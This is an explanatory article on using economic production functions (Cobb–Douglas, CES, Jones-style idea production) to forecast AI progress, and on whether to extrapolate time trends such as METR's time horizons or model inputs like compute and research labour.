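# Forecasting AI progress with production functions, and how much weight to give compute, labour and time

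## What a production function is and how it came to be used for AI

A production function is a formula that gives the output obtained from given amounts of inputs. Economists developed it to study industries such as manufacturing, where the inputs are workers and machines and the output is goods. Researchers who forecast artificial intelligence have since adopted it, using computing power, research work, data and time as inputs. The output is a more capable AI model, or a better method that lets developers train an equally good model more cheaply.

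A forecaster who has such a formula and can project its inputs can work out when AI will reach a given level of capability, and how that date would change if one input stopped growing. Compute means the number of calculations that hardware performs, which researchers normally count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Labour means research and engineering work, whether people or AI systems do it.

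### Inputs, output and elasticity

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and 100 units of compute, and its research output equals the square root of their product, which is 100 units. If it doubles both inputs, it produces 200. If it doubles only its compute, it produces about 141, because the same 100 people have to use twice the hardware. It would need four times as much compute to reach 200 without adding researchers.

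The output elasticity of an input is the percentage rise in output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. In the example, compute and labour each have an output elasticity of 0.5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the elasticity graphically as the slope of output against the input when both axes are logarithmic. If output is the input raised to some power, the elasticity is that power.

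The laboratory's formula is a case of the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines in a factory, compute in AI research) and L is labour. A is a productivity factor that covers everything else that affects output. The exponents α and 1−α are the output elasticities. They add up to one, so 1% more of both inputs gives 1% more output.

The Cobb-Douglas function is named after the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas. In *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, Douglas (1967) recalled plotting employment, capital and production in American manufacturing from 1899 to 1922 on logarithmic paper. The production curve ran between the other two, nearer to labour. He asked Cobb for a formula that would separate the contributions of labour and capital. Their fit gave labour an exponent of about 0.75, which means that 1% more labour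 brings about 0.75% more output. Theory implied that in competitive markets labour should also receive about 75% of the value of output, and income figures put its actual share at 74.1%. The formula already existed. Biddle (2012) credits it to Knut Wicksell and considers the innovation to be the statistical procedure for estimating it from data.

David Durand, an early critic, objected that Cobb and Douglas had assumed the exponents add up to one when they should have tested this, and Douglas accepted the point. The criticism applies equally to production functions for AI, because choosing a functional form settles some questions before anyone looks at the data.

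In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), Michael Douglas and Verstyuk applied the Cobb–Douglas function to AI almost unchanged. They used K for the stock of computing capacity and L for the number of people in relevant occupations, and compared the result with papers, patents and benchmark scores. They also reused the argument about income shares, inferring α from the share of research organisations' output that does not go to payroll.

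### How far one input can replace another

The Cobb–Douglas function fixes in advance how readily compute can replace researchers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which *The Elasticity of Substitution* traces to John Hicks in 1932 and Joan Robinson in 1933. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a firm that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%.

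In a Cobb–Douglas function σ always equals 1. The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") lets it take any non-negative value. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it in 1961, in a paper whose making *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) reconstructs from archives. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it for AI research as

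F(K, L) = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on compute. At σ = 1 this expression breaks down, and the Cobb–Douglas function takes its place. The table keeps the laboratory at 100 researchers, sets γ to 0.5 and raises only compute.

| Units of compute | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
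| 200 | 133 | 141 | 146 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 1,000 | 3,025 |
| Without limit | Approaches 200 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. With 100 researchers, the laboratory's output stays below 200 however much compute it buys. At the extreme of σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, and extra compute adds nothing. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the laboratory could produce something with no researchers. When σ is exactly 1, output has no ceiling, but each doubling of compute multiplies it by the same modest factor, here 1.41.

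The three columns differ by less than a tenth over a single doubling, but by a factor of fifteen over a hundredfold increase. Quite different values of σ can therefore fit past data about equally well and still produce very different forecasts.

For AI, the argument is mostly about the reverse case, in which labour grows and compute stays fixed, because AI systems may soon supply enormous amounts of research labour. Whitfill and Wu describe two positions. One is that more labour might make up for scarce compute, since researchers with more time to think can choose and design better experiments. The other is that ideas may eventually need large, expensive tests that thinking cannot replace.

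### The idea production equation

A factory's output leaves the building. Better algorithms stay, and later researchers start from them. Forecasters therefore need an equation for the speed at which algorithms improve, and most of them use a version of one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for the economy as a whole:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

Here A measures algorithmic efficiency. The letter is the same as in the Cobb–Douglas function, but A is now something that research produces. If developers can reach a given level of performance with half the training compute they once needed, A has doubled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

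Research effort, F(K, L), is a CES or Cobb–Douglas function of experiment compute, K, and labour, L. Experiment compute is the compute that developers use to try out ideas, rather than to train the final model. Whitfill and Wu call it research compute.

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. At φ = 1, a constant research effort raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. Below 1, ideas get harder to find. For example, with φ = 0.5, once algorithms have become four times as efficient, the same effort yields half the yearly percentage gain. Above 1, ideas get easier to find, and a constant effort would bring faster and faster growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, a steady rate of progress has needed more and more research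 labour as the easy discoveries ran out.

The exponent λ describes how speed changes when more effort goes in at the same time. Doubling the speed takes twice the effort at λ = 1 and four times the effort at λ = 0.5. Chan and colleagues say λ may be below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and because valuable projects can be hard to split up. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

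The notation varies, and the variation can mislead. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, start from the percentage growth rate and write

(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

with a single research input I. Multiplying both sides by A turns the exponent into 1−β, so φ = 1−β, and "ideas get harder to find" becomes β > 0. The research group Epoch AI, in its economic model *GATE* (2025), also works with the growth rate but uses the letter φ for what Erdil and colleagues call β. A positive φ there means that ideas get harder to find. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, φ = 0.5 has that meaning and φ = 1.5 has the opposite one.

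The version with β leads quickly to a useful result. Suppose research inputs grow at a steady exponential rate. Efficiency can then grow steadily only if A^(−β)·I^λ stays constant, which requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of I

The ratio λ/β, which many papers write as r, is called the "returns to research effort". If r is 1, algorithms improve as fast as research inputs grow. If r is 0.5, they improve half as fast. As long as β is positive, percentage gains slow when research effort stops growing. In an older model by Paul Romer, β = 0 and λ = 1, so a constant number of researchers sustains steady growth forever.

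Modellers disagree about which inputs belong in F. GATE uses total research spending. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses experiment compute alone. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI systems doing research. Leaving out labour simplifies the mathematics but, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge, it assumes that a large number of automated researchers could not speed up progress.

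### Effective compute

A model's performance depends on how much compute its developers use to train it and how well their algorithms use that compute. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute, C, by algorithmic efficiency, A. If algorithms are four times as efficient as they were in the base year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^25 effective FLOP.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) made early use of the idea. It estimated how much compute it would have taken to match the models of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012. The compute used in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold over that period, and algorithmic gains contributed a further factor of 25, so effective compute rose an estimated 7.5 million-fold.

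Effective compute is a less well-defined unit than FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that computing it requires choosing a measure of performance, such as a model's error in predicting text, and that efficiency gains on one measure may not match gains on another. Using a single multiplier also assumes that a new method saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence against this assumption. It finds that much of the measured gain appears only at large scale, and that the estimated rate of progress depends on which older algorithm serves as the reference. Epoch AI lists the same assumption among GATE's limitations. Effective compute is a convenient summary, but it is too imprecise to quote to two significant figures.

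A few authors use the term differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it to mean the research input that AI systems supply when they run on a given stock of hardware. This meaning concerns inference compute, the compute that runs a finished model, rather than the size of a training run.

### Two functions that share a name

"The production function of AI" can refer to two relationships. The first relates training compute, algorithms and data to a model's performance. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) uses the phrase in this sense, for the link from data and compute to average performance. Scaling laws, the regular curves that researchers find when they train similar models of different sizes, measure this relationship. The second is the idea production equation, which relates researchers and experiments to improvements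 in algorithms.

Training and research are easy to confuse here because both use compute. A developer with a new data centre can train a larger model, which raises performance directly, or its staff can run more experiments, which improves the algorithms for later models. "Compute drives AI progress" might be true of either use, but a forecaster can't use an elasticity measured for training runs to estimate the effect of compute used for experiments.

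Cunningham and colleagues keep the relationships apart and then join them, so that better algorithms make more capable models and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker need only two lines, given here with G for their performance function:

Y = G(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

C is training compute and E is experiment compute. Y is the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert takes) that an AI system completes with a stated reliability. They give reasons to think that G is a power function, with some exponent g. If both kinds of compute grow at the same steady rate, the time horizon then grows at g·(1 + λ/β) times that rate. The 1 represents the contribution of larger training runs, and λ/β that of the better algorithms that come from more experiments.

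### From Dafoe's agenda to working models

In 2018 Allan Dafoe, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that researchers model AI progress in this way. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) starts with a simpler strategy of finding a robust trend in one input, such as compute per dollar, and extending it. For this strategy, the trend must be able to credibly continue, and the forecaster needs some way to infer outcomes that matter from the input.

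A production function is an attempt to meet that second condition. Dafoe suggested causal or predictive models, which he called the "AI production function", that take compute, talent, data, investment and time as inputs, along with indicators such as earlier achievements. He wanted to know how performance scales with each input and how quickly a newcomer could buy them. He also asked which inputs would limit progress, and how likely a crucial one was to jump suddenly, for instance through an algorithmic breakthrough.

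Dafoe objected that experts made occasional ad hoc predictions, were right or wrong by amounts that nobody measured, and then perhaps changed their minds informally. He wanted explicit theories that would make many comparable predictions, which others could check over the years. His example was a model that uses past performance and trends in inputs to predict how long it will be until AI outperforms humans at a task. If such models failed, he wrote, "we will have hard evidence of our ignorance". The agenda also has an appendix on what makes a good forecasting target.

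Dafoe supplied questions but no equations, which forecasters adopted from growth economics in stages. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), itself a forecast of this type, describes those stages. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI as capable as a human, using the brain as a guide, and converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of compute. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE then made algorithmic progress depend on research inputs, through an equation of Jones's type. Meanwhile, Erdil and colleagues worked to estimate that equation from data, and their test cases included the chess program Stockfish.

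Forecasters mostly want dates from these models. The AI Futures model extrapolates time horizons to estimate how much effective compute a milestone such as the full automation of coding requires, then projects when developers will have that much. Forecasters also want to identify bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data and three separate uses of compute (training, experiments and running AI researchers) as inputs, any of which could hold back progress, depending on how well the others can replace it.

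They also want to know what happens if only one input changes. In the two-line model above, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows towards 2030. Under those projections, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend had continued. This four-year delay assumes that research labour has no separate effect. In an appendix they add labour, and progress then slows by less if the research workforce keeps growing while compute growth slows.

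## Whether to extrapolate over time or to model inputs

A forecaster who wants to know how capable AI will be in 2030 can plot past progress against the date and extend the line. This requires one data series and no theory. The forecaster can instead forecast the inputs to a production function and calculate the output. This requires more data, and each input forecast adds a possible source of error.

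A time trend uses the date as a proxy for all the inputs that grew during the period, since time itself doesn't improve a technology. Suppose output has an elasticity of 0.5 for compute and 0.3 for labour, and that compute grows by 40% a year and labour by 10%. Output then grows by roughly 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 23% a year, and a line through the past data fits well. If compute growth falls to 20%, output growth falls to 13%, but the extended line still rises by 23% a year.

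There are only a few years of usable AI data for choosing between extrapolating over time and modelling inputs, but researchers have compared the two approaches using decades of data on other technologies.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general form of Moore's law is a time trend in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year. Wright's law, which comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, is about the simplest possible model of inputs. Under it, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the number of units ever made) doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

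Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of annual data. They fitted each formula to the data before a given year, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. These hindcasts gave them 37,745 errors to analyse.

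Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on annual production, which represents economies of scale, did worse at short horizons. A formula that combined annual and cumulative production did worse at long horizons, and Moore's law did too, to a lesser extent. The evidence that errors grew faster under Moore's law than under Wright's was borderline statistically significant.

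These differences were all small. When the fitted error curves are converted back into costs, the typical forecast from every formula in the ranking was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

The sixth formula, from the economist William Nordhaus, included both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the ranking. When time and production rise together, a regression can't easily separate their effects, and a small change in the data can change the estimates a lot. Anyone who adds a time trend to a model of AI inputs faces the same problem.

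### Error bars for a time trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far one should trust a time trend. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

next year's log cost = this year's log cost + average change + random shock

In an ordinary trend line, a bad year is a temporary departure, and costs return to the line. In a random walk, the shock stays, and later changes start from the new level. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest observation and adds the average yearly change over the last m years. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error τ years ahead is proportional to

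τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in estimating the average change from m years of data, and the effect of that error grows with every year of the forecast. With five years of data, the terms are equal at a horizon of five years. At twenty years they are 20 and 80, so most of the expected error comes from uncertainty about the average change.

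Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each based on only five yearly changes in cost, at horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. The model matched them when it let part of each shock carry over into the next year. Errors were smaller when the hindcasts used longer records, roughly as expected if each technology's underlying rate of improvement is stable.

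That is good evidence for time trends, but the 53 technologies came from a set of 66. The other 13 were excluded because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. One of them was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies to exclude, so the error bars are probably too narrow for a technology whose future improvement is in doubt.

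For solar panels, the method used 33 yearly changes and projected that costs would keep falling by about 10% a year. It gave a roughly 5% probability that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

AI has a shorter record. If its progress behaves like a random walk with drift, the two terms become equal about seven years ahead for a trend fitted to data since 2019, and about three years ahead for one fitted only to data since 2023. Fast progress may also increase forecast errors, since Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies with the fastest-falling costs had the largest shocks.

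### Why the two laws agree, and when they part

It may seem odd that knowing how much of a product the world has made helps so little in forecasting its cost. The explanation takes three lines of algebra. Write c for cost, t for time and x for cumulative production:

Moore's law: c = c₀·e^(−μt)

Wright's law: c = b·x^(−w)

Exponential growth in production: x = x₀·e^(nt)

Substituting the third line into the second gives c = b·x₀^(−w)·e^(−wnt), which is Moore's law with μ = wn. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate n, the two laws describe the same curve, so no amount of cost data can establish which is right. Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured values of w were close to μ/n.

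Solar panels show what happens when growth changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates w at 0.380 for solar panels, so each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by 23%. Cumulative production grew at a continuous rate of 0.318 a year, doubling about every 26 months. Wright's law implies that the price fell at a rate of 0.380 × 0.318 = 0.121 a year, which matches the rate measured directly from prices. The table starts from a price of 100 and applies each law for ten years.

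| Growth of cumulative production | Production multiplies by | Price under Moore's law | Price under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at 0.318 a year | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| Halves to 0.159 | 5 | 30 | 55 |
| Doubles to 0.636 | 578 | 30 | 9 |

The forecasts eventually differ by a factor of nearly two if growth halves and by more than three if it doubles, but the difference would take years to show in prices. After growth halves, the two forecasts diverge by about 0.06 a year in logarithmic terms, while a typical random shock to the price of solar panels is about 0.15 a year. The gap takes about six years to match the accumulated shocks. A forecaster who watched only prices could keep using the wrong law for most of a decade, whereas production figures would show the change in growth at once.

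Lafond and colleagues also reran the hindcasts for 51 technologies with the same five-year windows and 20-year limit. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew future production. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

Part of the reason is that cumulative production adds up everything made so far, so a boom or slump in one year hardly changes it. By their approximation, if annual production grows at 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production has only about a twentieth of the variance of the growth rate of annual production. Wright's law can outperform a time trend only if cumulative production has fluctuated enough to reveal the exponent, which it rarely had in these data.

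The hindcasts are therefore little evidence of which law would do better after a large change in growth. Nagy and colleagues acknowledged that their database had too few cases in which production did not grow exponentially. Lafond and colleagues cite two studies with conflicting results. Alberth found Wright's law far better, while Magee and colleagues found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

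The direction of causation is also uncertain. Making more solar panels may lower their price, but a lower price also leads people to buy more panels. If the second effect explains most of the correlation between production and price, a government that subsidised production would lower the price by less than Wright's law implies. An input model can predict the effect of changing an input only to the extent that the input causes the output.

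### Time trends in AI

The same algebra applies to AI. In the two-line model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, steady growth in compute makes the time horizon grow exponentially. A good fit to the time trend is therefore not evidence against the input model, or vice versa.

In these conditions the time trend is hard to improve on, because it has only one slope to estimate and no input to forecast. Lafond and colleagues reach the same conclusion for other technologies. When experience grows exponentially, they find that Moore's law, which extrapolates over time, is simpler than an experience curve and almost as accurate.

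AI progress has not kept to a single rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the main series of time horizons. In January, it estimated that they had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023 (METR, 2026). Over three years, the first rate would multiply the time horizon by about 48 and the second by about 330. A forecaster cannot tell from the time trend alone which period to use.

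Ajeya Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for a possible speed-up and forecast 24 hours, with an 80% chance of a figure below about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

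Research labour is one input that may be growing faster, because AI systems now do some of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one developer. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the conclusion is right, though, a trend fitted to 2024 and 2025 reflects a mix of inputs that has since changed.

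An input model can account for such a change, but its forecast becomes less precise. In the analysis by Lafond and colleagues, the error in the estimated exponent is multiplied by the future growth of the input. If the input grows twice as fast as before, the part of the expected squared error that comes from the exponent is four times as large.

### The argument that time horizons are levelling off

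The opposite risk is that progress slows. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data were as consistent with a coming plateau as with exponential growth. They used the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

They first fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. The fit put the inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest, at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

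That comparison is weaker than it looks. Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid that minimised squared errors in the time horizon, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the time horizon. Each curve does well by its own standard, and METR's explains 98% of the variance in the logarithms. Squared errors in the time horizon depend almost entirely on the last few models, since GPT-4's time horizon was only a few minutes and GPT-5's was over two hours. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and both curves were fitted to all the data, so the comparison doesn't test how well either would have predicted later models from earlier ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and offer the plateau as a plausible alternative to METR's trend, not a rebuttal of it.

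METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives another reason for caution. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The second model in the paper has more theory behind it. It treats the time horizon as the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for the training that teaches it to reason step by step. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The paper also proves that a product of several sigmoids, spaced out over time, keeps growing rapidly until the last one passes its inflection point, and then levels off. On this view, the exponential growth came from a series of breakthroughs, each arriving as gains from the previous one slowed, and it will end if no further breakthrough comes.

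Later measurements count heavily against the single sigmoid. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR put GPT-5, released two months after that point, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes near GPT-5 has a ceiling of at most about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had probably passed that ceiling before the paper appeared. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 later in February, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was above the ceiling. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but that is unlikely to account for a jump to 12 hours.

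The two-part model takes longer to test, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. The relevant evidence is METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about twice what the long-run trend implied for the end of 2026. Growth was faster than the exponential the paper had disputed, five months after the projected inflection in reasoning.

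The new figures are less certain than the old ones. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would take to complete them. The result also applies mainly to work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A trend built from checkable tasks would not show a plateau in work that needs judgement.

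The time-horizon scale complicates arguments about the shape of the growth curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But some of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to the first horizons above half an hour occurred because tasks in that range differed little in difficulty, whereas later growth required progress on tasks that differed more.

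The dates predicted in the paper by Ge and colleagues were wrong, but the paper is right that a past exponential doesn't guarantee that another breakthrough will arrive on time. Their own model can't predict a breakthrough either, because it is also a time trend, and its only variables are an AI model's release date and whether it has reasoning training. To forecast when gains from reasoning will run out, we would need to know how much compute and research developers are putting into it, how quickly those inputs can keep growing, and how much each increase still adds.

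## Choosing the measure of AI progress to predict

How much an extra unit of compute adds to AI progress depends on how the forecaster measures that progress. Unlike car manufacturing, where output can be counted in cars, AI development has no natural unit of output, so forecasters have used measures as different as patent counts and the accuracy with which a model predicts text. For 2026, one of these measures shows a roughly sevenfold acceleration at OpenAI, while others show none.

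### Papers, patents and benchmark records

Counts of papers and patents have the longest records. Douglas and Verstyuk found that both doubled about every ten years over the long run, although patents grew much faster after 2012. Neither count has a ceiling, but counting papers gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor variation and misses whatever companies keep secret. If AI makes papers easier to write, their number will rise faster than knowledge does.

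Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, measure what models can do, but only within a limited range. For example, around 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and differences that small could be noise. A high score can also overstate how useful a model is. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real software bugs, but according to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass the benchmark's automatic tests.

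Douglas and Verstyuk wanted a series that wouldn't run out in this way. Their Aggregate State of the Art in ML Index (ASOTA) covers 8,858 pairs of a task and a dataset, such as translation from English to German on a particular set of sentences. They compare it to a stock-market index. ASOTA rises when a new model beats the record for a pair, with more weight given to pairs that have more contributions. It also rises when researchers introduce a new pair, so it can grow indefinitely even though each benchmark has a maximum score. It has doubled every 2.5 to 3 years.

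The rule that removes the ceiling also makes the units hard to interpret. A burst of new benchmarks raises ASOTA even if models haven't improved much, and the same rise in 2012 and in 2020 reflects different sets of tasks. ASOTA also covers only the abilities that researchers have chosen to turn into benchmarks.

### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, deals with saturated benchmarks differently. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the simplest version, the chance that a model solves a question is

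p = 1/(1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable scores if other models link the tests. Harder benchmarks can therefore replace saturated ones without breaking the series, and the index has no fixed ceiling.

A drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that the scores have meaning only in relation to the benchmarks. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 152 to 158, but this isn't a count of units of capability. *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where the size of the gaps between scores depends on modelling assumptions, so a rise from 115 to 130 needn't be the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 100.

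Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose 90% faster from April 2024 than before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. *General capability* points out that both measures rely on benchmarks whose content depends heavily on what current models can do, so their agreement may reflect a shared error. Epoch AI also tested an index of mathematics results, which accelerated, and one based on WeirdML V2, which did not. WeirdML V2 allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not used their recent reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) to improve performance under such restrictions. If so, the ECI's acceleration partly reflects which skills developers chose to train.

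It also partly reflects which company was in the lead. In a late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the ECI scores by developer. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's rose at the same rate until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar factor. Nostalgebraist suggests that both companies may have had the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning at different times. In an index of the industry's best model, this would look the same as a general acceleration.

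Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes its unreleased models. METR used it to estimate how much progress at Anthropic has accelerated. METR's graph has a trend of 29 points a year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with different selections of models. Without the Sonnet models, the data fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't settle which selection is right.

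### Task length

METR's time horizon has the most intuitive unit of any of these measures. Nguyen and Fithian describe how METR obtained it before the update of November 2026. METR designed 228 software tasks and paid professional engineers to attempt them, usually about four times each. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks there were too few valid attempts, and METR used an expert's figure instead. It then ran each AI on the tasks and fitted

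log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

where p is the AI's chance of success and t is the human time. The time horizon is the t at which p is 50%, which is 2^(a/b).

The number a is an ability score much like those in the ECI. The last step puts it into an exponent, so a steady rise in a appears as exponential growth in hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's time horizons, plotted on a logarithmic scale, were almost identical to ability scores from their own model. *How to game the METR plot* reports that a model's plain accuracy on METR's main set of tasks is enough to predict the trend.

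Task length has no upper limit in principle, but the METR tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed only went up to about 30 hours, and time horizon estimates become unstable as models approach that limit. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR corrected a modelling mistake, its estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones, according to *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

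The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error in the human times as large as the spread between individual engineers would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting the engineers' failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. This supports using time horizons to estimate the return on an input, but makes it risky to use the same curve to predict when AI will reach a time horizon of a particular number of hours.

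The measure leaves out most kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian report that when METR tried the method on understanding videos, human time correlated little with AI success. A five-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for five hours, since AI systems usually finish much faster than people. Developers may also have trained on some of the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST have public solutions, and HCAST supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in METR's original set.

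### One improvement on several scales

Suppose a developer raises training compute tenfold twice, and each increase quadruples the odds that its model answers a benchmark question correctly. The index and time-horizon figures are also hypothetical and assume the same gain in ability at each step. The elasticity is the log of the output ratio divided by the log of the compute ratio.

| Measure | At first | Compute × 10 | Compute × 100 | Elasticity, first step | Elasticity, second step |
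|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 50% | 80% | 94% | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Benchmark error rate | 50% | 20% | 6% | −0.40 | −0.53 |
| Index | 130 | 140 | 150 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| The same index minus 100 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Time horizon | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Compute seems to have almost stopped helping when progress is measured by the benchmark score. The error rate gives the opposite impression, though it contains the same information. The index's elasticity depends on where its designers happened to put zero, so it is better to report the gain as ten points per tenfold increase in compute. The time horizon shows no diminishing returns, and 1% more compute adds about 0.8% to it.

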